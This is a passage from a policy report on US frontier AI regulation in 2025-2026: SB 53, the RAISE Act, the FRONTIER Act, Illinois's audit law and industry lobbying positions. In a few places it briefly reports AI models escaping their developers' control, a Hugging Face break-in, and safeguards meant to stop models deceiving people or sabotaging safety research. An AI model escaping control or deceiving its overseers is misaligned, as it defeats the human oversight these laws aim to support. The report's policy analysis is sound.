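Unable to get preemption through Congress, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A photograph in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) shows Cruz and Sacks beside him at the signing. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan had already recommended considering a state's AI rules in funding decisions.

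A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order did not block either transparency law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January. The order could still undermine either law indirectly, if the task force persuaded a court to strike it down or the state weakened it to keep federal money.

No lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act has come to light, from the task force or from a company. This is weak evidence that opponents accept the laws, because New York's duties do not begin until January 2027 and a company may prefer to let the government bring the case. The administration has also had other targets. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Federal Trade Commission warned that month that following a state AI law might expose a company to federal liability, it used Colorado's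 law against discrimination as its example.

The White House followed the order with recommendations to Congress in March 2026. CSIS reports that the recommendations called for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. TechNet responded that members of both parties increasingly saw a federal framework as "essential".

Leading the Future had already started a separate campaign for federal rules. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, planned to spend $10 million promoting "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. In January 2026 the nonprofit also signed a coalition letter asking Congress for a "comprehensive, durable national approach to AI governance" (Independent Women, 2026). A uniform national law could contain strict duties or none, so these appeals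 show that the network wanted preemption but do not establish which federal rules it would accept in return.

### What Andreessen Horowitz would accept

Andreessen Horowitz was much more specific in April 2025, when it called AI transparency proposals unconstitutional and especially harmful to startups, which it said would face "extraordinarily expensive" compliance costs, according to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025). Some of those proposals were in Congress, so the firm was objecting to federal rules as well as state ones, but it also offered an alternative.

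Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gives the fullest version in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The firm says Congress "should consider requiring" developers of base models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, to publish a short list of "AI model facts", which it compares to a nutrition label. Less powerful models would be exempt, and no developer would have to reveal trade secrets.

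| | SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the model | Website and contact details | Yes |
| Release date | Yes | Yes |
| Languages | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Output only | Both |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions on use | Yes | Terms of service or license |
| Period the training data covers | No | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers | No |
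| Role of outside evaluators | Large developers | No |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | No |
| Incident reports to the government | Yes | No |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Large developers, in confidence | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Not specified |

The firm therefore accepts a mandatory disclosure rule, and its list covers nearly all the routine information in an SB 53 transparency report. The list leaves out everything the law requires developers to publish about how dangerous their models might be or what they are doing about it.

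The constitutional limit on compelled disclosure, which the firm cites, is part of the explanation. Every item on its list is a plain fact. The firm also argues that a disclosure is useful only if it helps people choose between products. That standard is sensible for labels but poorly suited to SB 53, which aims to inform governments and researchers about rare disasters. A developer's plan to prevent theft of its model's weights might be useful to the state even though it may not help a customer choose a chatbot.

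For catastrophic risks, the firm would have a federal technical office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control, and lawmakers would respond to "evidence, not headlines". The roadmap does not say that developers would have to hand over their own findings. Since developers usually know the most about their unreleased models, the office could have trouble gathering the evidence the firm wants lawmakers to wait for.

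The firm is less opposed to mandatory safety procedures when children are involved. It says lawmakers should require AI providers to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, including how to refer them to crisis services. So it cannot consistently object to every law that requires a company to write down how it handles a danger. It could reply that the harm to children is better established, but that argument depends on current evidence, which new incidents could change.

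a16z does not oppose every federal rule on how companies build models. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, it wrote that the federal government should take responsibility for laws on the "design, construction, and performance of AI models". This is in tension with its slogan that governments should regulate harmful use instead of development. The two positions fit together better if a16z means that only Congress may regulate development and should do so sparingly.

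Other startup investors have supported heavier federal rules for the larger companies that startups compete with. In July 2026 more than 200 startups, investors and growing companies, including Y Combinator, formed the Little Tech Association. The association backs several federal bills to promote competition with dominant technology platforms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues. Y Combinator evidently does not object in general to regulating technology companies, at least when the rules would help the startups it funds.

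### The draft that copied SB 53

The fairest test of the trade associations came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock writes that Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said she agreed to join him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws.

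Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the same $500 million revenue threshold, the same published framework, and the same deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours for reporting incidents. But the draft added three substantial burdens:

- **Audits.** Large developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors, who would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.
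- **Daily fines.** Penalties could reach $1 million a day, where SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.
- **Minimum standards.** The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks and model reports. Bullock's example of the problem is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

In return, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said this would cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and a new Illinois law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also override California's training data law without providing a close equivalent. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties. Bullock thought courts might read the preemption clause more broadly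 than the sponsors intended, because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

Opponents who objected only to states making the rules should have welcomed this draft, apart from its extra burdens. NetChoice responded almost exactly this way. Patrick Hedger, who had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act a year earlier, called the draft "commendable, especially because it creates a federal standard", according to NetChoice, but wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that might expose trade secrets.

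Hedger did not repeat the compelled-speech objection from his letter on the RAISE Act, although the June draft required much the same descriptions of risk. Either he no longer thought the objection important or he was willing to set it aside for a federal standard. He was more consistent about audits, which NetChoice also opposed in Illinois that month. He praised the draft's study of government censorship, penalties for people who misuse AI, and education programs, but did not mention the safety disclosures among the things he admired.

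TechNet had called a $1 million fine excessive in California. When a federal draft proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, its president, Linda Moore, said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules, according to TechNet. A month later she called it "a constructive starting point". These were polite remarks about a draft, and TechNet could still have fought the fines in private. But it was much less polite about the smaller fine in California, which suggests that the size of the fine was never its main concern.

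OpenAI had published its own plan for a federal law two days before the draft came out. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the plan proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This at least partly answered Miles Brundage's complaint that the company had no coherent federal policy. OpenAI had earlier asked Newsom for a way around separate state duties, and it was now proposing similar duties for the whole country.

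Many supporters of the state laws rejected the draft even though it contained SB 53's main duties and more. Many people on both sides cared more about who would control future laws than about what the draft required. Brad Carson, who runs Public First and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Two union presidents gave the draft a "hard no", and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

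Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. He suggested that Congress override only the state laws the bill would replace, and predicted that most AI safety advocates would then support it or stay neutral.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues moved close to that compromise on July 23, 2026, when they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the draft's rules for frontier developers but drops the sections on jobs, education and research. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's preemption clause covers only incident reporting, outside auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

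The summary leaves unclear whether the clause would apply to laws already in force. It says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" in those areas, which might spare such laws, but it also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. It mentions no three-year limit.

The bill bases developers' duties on their revenue and spending. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would have to retain a licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. A startup without revenue would be exempt from the two heavier sets of duties however much it spent,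 which addresses one of the investors' complaints about the original RAISE Act.

The biggest addition is an emergency power, and neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act contains anything like it. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on new findings. A company could contest the order in court, and would face fines of up to $10 million a day for ignoring it.

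The FRONTIER Act is therefore a poor test of whether opponents would accept SB 53's duties from Congress. A company could oppose the Act because of its emergency orders and still be willing to publish a safety framework.

TechNet did not endorse the revised bill. Moore said that the country needed a federal framework for national security risks and welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation", according to TechNet. She had praised the June draft, which overrode more state laws and gave the government less power over developers. Both provisions changed in the revision, so her cooler response doesn't show which change mattered to her.

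The revision partly won over some critics on the other side, including ARI, which published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, also called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

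### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators have discussed going further. By September 2026, Cruz was working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. These details come from Reuters' anonymous sources, as reported in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The senators had published no text by September 14.

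A duty of care and a bar on dangerous releases were central to SB 1047. Only 15 months before the talks, Cruz had led the campaign for a moratorium with no safety duties, so his part in them shows how far the debate had moved. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Former opponents of SB 1047 who accepted such a bill would be accepting from Congress much of what they had called unworkable in California. No text has been published, so none of them has had to take a position.

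| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors | Yearly audits, plus continuous checks on the largest developers | Disputed; the negotiators disagree over who should run tests |
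| Power to stop a model | Courts, at an attorney general's request | Commerce Department, in an emergency | Government, if it judges a release unsafe |
| State laws it would override | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | State AI laws; exact scope not public |
| Progress | Released for comment on June 4 | Referred to House committees on July 23 | No text as of mid-September |

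### Who backed which proposal

The next table shows what the main actors said about the proposals that had a public text or a list of supporters. A blank cell means no public position was found.

| | 2025 moratorium | Cruz's 2025 framework | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Supported | Supported | | |
| American Innovators Network | Supported | Supported | | |
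| Leading the Future | Did not yet exist | | | |
| NetChoice | Supported | Supported | Praised it but wanted changes to audits and data sharing | |
| TechNet | Supported | Supported | "A constructive starting point" | Welcomed the discussion without endorsing the bill |
| Consumer Technology Association | Supported | | | |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Supported | Supported | | |
| Google | Supported | | | |
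| Meta | Supported | Supported | | |
| Microsoft | | Supported | | |
| OpenAI | | | Had just proposed its own federal framework | |
| Anthropic | Opposed | | | |

The lack of a recorded position from Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future matters most, because both had spent heavily to argue that Congress should act. They may have been negotiating privately, and both would have had reason to avoid antagonizing the two representatives most likely to deliver preemption. The White House was no more enthusiastic. Axios reported when the draft came out that it had been skeptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies.

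Andreessen Horowitz did take a public position on a different federal question in July, when it joined Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in urging the Trump administration not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that the signatories thought restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers. The firm will evidently resist federal as well as state rules when they threaten the kind of AI its startups use, although limiting access to a model is much more restrictive than requiring a safety report.

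Anthropic has treated state and federal law as complements. Cesar Fernandez, who heads its state and local government relations, said the company wanted laws that "meaningfully" raise safety standards for the most capable systems. It has backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Lau, Frame and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's effort to bring the states to a common baseline.

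### What opponents wanted in return

None of the trade associations or investors that fought the state laws has publicly backed a federal version of SB 53's safety disclosures for its own sake. NetChoice and TechNet came close to accepting one, but only in a draft that would also have overridden the state laws, and the override was the part they praised. Andreessen Horowitz's own plan includes a binding disclosure rule, but it leaves out the safety information that makes up most of SB 53.

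OpenAI is the best candidate for an exception. Before Obernolte and Trahan published their offer, OpenAI had used its blueprint to ask Congress to adopt the substance of the state laws. But OpenAI already had to follow SB 53, so a similar federal law would add little to its costs, and uniformity was a large part of what it wanted. Its support would be stronger evidence if it also accepted a federal law that left states free to demand more.

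At least eight of the companies and groups in the table backed a moratorium that would have overridden state laws and imposed no duties, while none of them is known to have backed duties without preemption. An opponent who cared only about a single set of rules might have asked for those rules along with the moratorium. The trade associations may have expected Congress to write them later. However, they became friendlier to federal duties only after Congress had twice failed to pass preemption alone, and by then they could get preemption only by accepting safety duties.

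That timing makes it hard to tell whether opponents objected to state rules or acted out of self-interest. A company that wanted no enforceable rules would also have started with the moratorium and settled for a federal bill when it had to. But NetChoice and TechNet spoke well of a draft with heavier penalties than California's, which counts against the self-interest view. They could have attacked it, as several unions and safety groups did, and helped to defeat it.

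Congress has not yet forced opponents to decide whether they would accept the same rules in federal law. No federal AI standard had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee when LegiScan's record, *US HB9925* (2026), was last updated in the fall, and the bill will die if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard with tougher oversight. If they propose one that leaves state laws in place, opponents will have to say whether they would accept the duties without the preemption.

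## What the laws have cost, and the reception of a third law in Illinois

SB 53's full requirements apply to only a handful of companies, and most of them had published safety policies before any law required it. The law's direct cost therefore looks small, so cost is a weak explanation for opposition that continued after the amendments. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a similar law with one expensive addition, yearly outside audits. The same opponents' reaction to that law is a further test of their position.

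### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European Union's (WilmerHale, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*, 2025), and few models had reached it when Newsom signed the law. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three had: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded from these estimates that the law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

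That count is almost certainly too low. Epoch's figures are outside estimates, while the law depends on the computing power a developer actually used. Anthropic had no model among the three, yet it published a framework written for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, also names Google DeepMind and Meta as targets of the law.

| Developer | Above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Duties under SB 53 |
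|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by Epoch's estimate | Yes | Full |
| xAI | Yes, by Epoch's estimate | Probably; CSIS cites projections in the billions | Full, if revenue passed the line in the previous year |
| Anthropic | Treats itself as covered | Yes | Full |
| Google, Meta | Probably | Yes | Full, if above the computing threshold |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Probably not, since it has little to sell | Basic at most |
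| Startup that fine-tunes a smaller open model | No | No | None |
| Business that licenses another company's model | No | Irrelevant | None |

The law counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, but this rarely matters to a startup. If a startup uses 10^24 operations to adapt an open model that took 3 × 10^25 to train, the total is less than a third of the threshold. It is less clear whether the law covers a startup that adapts a model already above the threshold. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advised companies that "train or substantially modify" large models to make compliance a priority. Even if the law did cover it, a startup with revenue below $500 million would have only the basic duties.

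Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue, could become a frontier developer as soon as it started training a large enough model, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a guide for developers. It would then have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report on each new model, with routine facts such as its release date and intended uses. It would not need a safety framework or a public summary of its risk assessments, and if it released no models, it would have no transparency reports to publish.

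So no company that fits the Little Tech description has the full duties, unless that description includes companies with half a billion dollars in revenue. The claim that SB 53 hurts startups has to depend on indirect effects, such as higher prices for the models they build on, or on future laws with lower thresholds.

### What compliance costs

The evidence on compliance costs is mostly indirect. In April 2025, Andreessen Horowitz predicted very high costs for startups, but SB 53 did not yet contain any transparency requirements, and the final law does not impose the expensive ones on startups.

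The cost to a large developer depends on what it was already doing. Companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen promised to do so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and a coding startup called Magic. Magic's inclusion suggests that even a small company can afford to write such a document. A voluntary policy costs less than a legally required one, though, because the company doesn't have to pay lawyers to check every promise in it.

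CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A law that required good testing would have been expensive for the other four, but SB 53 mostly lets each company decide how much testing to promise.

At a deliberately high guess, a developer might employ 20 people full-time on SB 53 at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That would be 2 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, which is a noticeable expense. For Anthropic, with revenue of about $65 billion a year, it would be less than 0.02 percent.

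The penalties are smaller still. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company at the threshold earns in about 17 hours and Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Fines for several violations could add up to more, but fines on this scale cannot explain much of the opposition from the largest companies.

In August 2026, OpenAI commented on the cost of tighter security that SB 53 did not require. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said the new safeguards also used a meaningful amount of computing power. These remarks are better evidence of what a heavier law might cost than of what SB 53 has cost.

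### SB 53's first year

So far, SB 53 has mainly replaced a patchwork of self-regulation with a statutory system, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy and published its SB 53 framework separately, which let it distinguish legal requirements from its voluntary commitments. xAI also published a framework, though a vague one.

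The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without required safeguards. The group said the framework required special safeguards for models in that category, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

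OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

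The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release has become public. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that the law can burden developers beyond the fine. A developer that writes a detailed framework gives its critics more to hold against it, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague language. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company picks its own plan, updates it as needed, and tells the truth about it.

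The accusation also arose much as the law's critics had expected. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without audits, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

The summer's incidents exposed another gap in the law. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes by their own models within days of OpenAI disclosing the similar Hugging Face break-in, and that none of these events triggered the law. The companies disclosed them voluntarily, so a law meant to produce evidence about AI risk added nothing to what the public knew about the year's best-known incidents.

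Even so, Bailey's report for the free-market AEI endorsed mandated transparency in October 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost ten months and Illinois had gone further. It did so partly because mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex makes that benefit less certain, since OpenAI could defend itself with its own interpretation of the commitments it had written.

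### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It takes most of its definitions, thresholds and structure from California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies three main additions:

- **Audits.** A large developer must hire an independent auditor.
- **Internal reporting.** Whistleblowers get stronger procedures for raising concerns inside a company.
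- **Local rules.** Cities and counties may not regulate AI themselves.

The audits check whether a developer complies with the law and with its own framework. They begin a year after the rest of the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum fines match New York's, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them.

Illinois is a useful second test because its law includes audits, which California and New York had both dropped. CSIS links both decisions to industry opposition. A company that tolerated SB 53 because it cost so little would be expected to object to the audits in Illinois.

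The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The lighter SB 53 had drawn 15 no votes in California. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April, which made the danger of AI hacking much more concrete, may be part of the reason for the difference. The Hugging Face break-in became public after Pritzker had signed the bill, so it cannot explain the weaker opposition in Illinois.

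### Who supported the Illinois bill

The table compares positions on the two bills before each governor signed. A blank cell means the position is unknown.

| | SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported it | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments instead | Supported it |
| TechNet | Opposed unless amended | Objected to the audits |
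| NetChoice | | Asked for a veto |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft | | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | | |

OpenAI's change is the most striking. It had praised SB 53 and the RAISE Act only once their final terms were settled, when it gave up nothing by doing so. In Illinois, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill while it was still before the legislature, Springfield Business Journal reported. The bill also made audits a new legal duty, so OpenAI's support for it is better evidence that the company would accept some additional cost than its earlier statements were.

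This is still limited evidence, because the auditors will largely test OpenAI against standards it wrote, and a federal law could override the requirement before 2028. OpenAI also had a strategic reason to help. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the three state laws as proof of a consensus that Congress should now adopt nationally, and each compatible state law strengthens that case. Calvin was less impressed by the company's account of its history, and said on X that its line about supporting SB 53 was "a little funny".

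Anthropic had already called for stronger duties, so supporting the Illinois law was a smaller change of position for it. Its state and local policy team praised Illinois for being the first to combine transparency with independent verification, according to StateScoop. This endorsement counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted only rules it already followed. It does not rule out Sacks's version, in which a rich company welcomes costs that a smaller rival would struggle to bear.

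The trade associations changed their positions less. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a "fierce tech lobby", not including Anthropic or OpenAI, that opposed the bill. At a committee hearing on May 20, TechNet's Ninia Linero said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection was reasonable, because AI auditing is a young industry and two competent auditors might disagree about whether a framework had worked.

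TechNet's conduct two weeks later suggests that it meant what it said. The federal draft of June 4 also required audits, but by federally licensed auditors, and TechNet welcomed it as a basis for discussion. A group that wanted no enforcement would have had little reason to treat the two proposals differently. But preemption may have mattered more to TechNet than licensing, since the federal draft offered both.

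NetChoice asked for a veto of the Illinois bill but not of the lighter SB 53, so its behavior fits the cost view better than its rhetoric does. Critics also complained that the Illinois law "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*). Their complaint resembles the argument that such rules protect large companies, although the Illinois audits apply only to large companies.

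Pritzker gave the sponsors' usual explanation for the lack of a federal law, that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The two richest AI startups had just supported the Illinois bill, so the charge cannot apply to the whole industry.

### The cost of later rules

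Opponents can answer that they were worried about the cost of later laws, not the present cost. A company that cares only about cost could then oppose a law it can easily afford. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $1 million a year complying with SB 53 and expects a later law to cost it $50 million a year. If fighting SB 53 made the later law 10 percent less likely, the fight would be worth $5 million a year, five times the cost of complying.

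Events since 2025 have strengthened this reply. Besides the Illinois audits, California enacted two bills in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognized system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). On November 18, less than 14 months after signing SB 53, Newsom proposed minimum safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency powers to shut down AI systems, and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide what becomes of the plan.

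SB 53 makes such growth easier by requiring the state to revisit the law every year, as its designers intended. Ziosi and colleagues write that the law should not be "the final chapter" and that California will need better reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic.

But SB 53 did not necessarily cause the heavier proposals, and the same is true of the RAISE Act and its proposed successor. If SB 53 had failed, the Hugging Face break-in might have led lawmakers straight back to SB 1047.

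The pattern of support also fits this reply poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay to comply with almost any future rule on frontier models, yet both backed a stricter law in Illinois. Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network, which spoke for companies that SB 53 mostly exempts, objected more firmly to lighter laws. They may worry that later laws will reach smaller developers. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed additions could become a "moat" against newer competitors if they eventually applied to more companies. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

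The industry has supported state laws but still wants lighter federal ones. While Newsom was deciding on the September bills, executives of top AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale.

### The cost of many states

Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at the free-market Hoover Institution, calls the other hidden cost "the 50-state tollbooth problem". In Hoover's *The Regulatory State(s)*, he compares state AI rules to the tolls on the Rhine in medieval Germany. Traffic had to keep stopping to pay, and the combined tolls could be unaffordable even if each one was small.

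The comparison does not yet fit frontier AI well, because a developer can use much of the same work in every state. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws nearly identical, and Crowell & Moring calls them "essentially a national framework". A developer can write one safety framework for all three. Illinois and California both allow 15 days for most incident reports, so a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet the other two. If all three states fined a developer the maximum for a first violation, it would owe $3 million, or 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company with full duties.

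Lawyers at Skadden are more concerned. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act adds to an "emerging patchwork". They are most likely to be right about audits. WilmerHale notes that California, Connecticut and Virginia each have their own state-recognized auditing systems. If states require different auditors or tests, a developer will have to pay for similar work several times.

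Thresholds that differ between states would be worse for smaller companies. Massachusetts is considering a bill with the same revenue threshold as SB 53, but a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, has no revenue threshold. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power in the past year and over $5 million on a particular model, and would require outside audits. The bill is not close to passing, but if it passed, a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence could face the heavy duties in Michigan that it avoids in California because its revenue is below the threshold.
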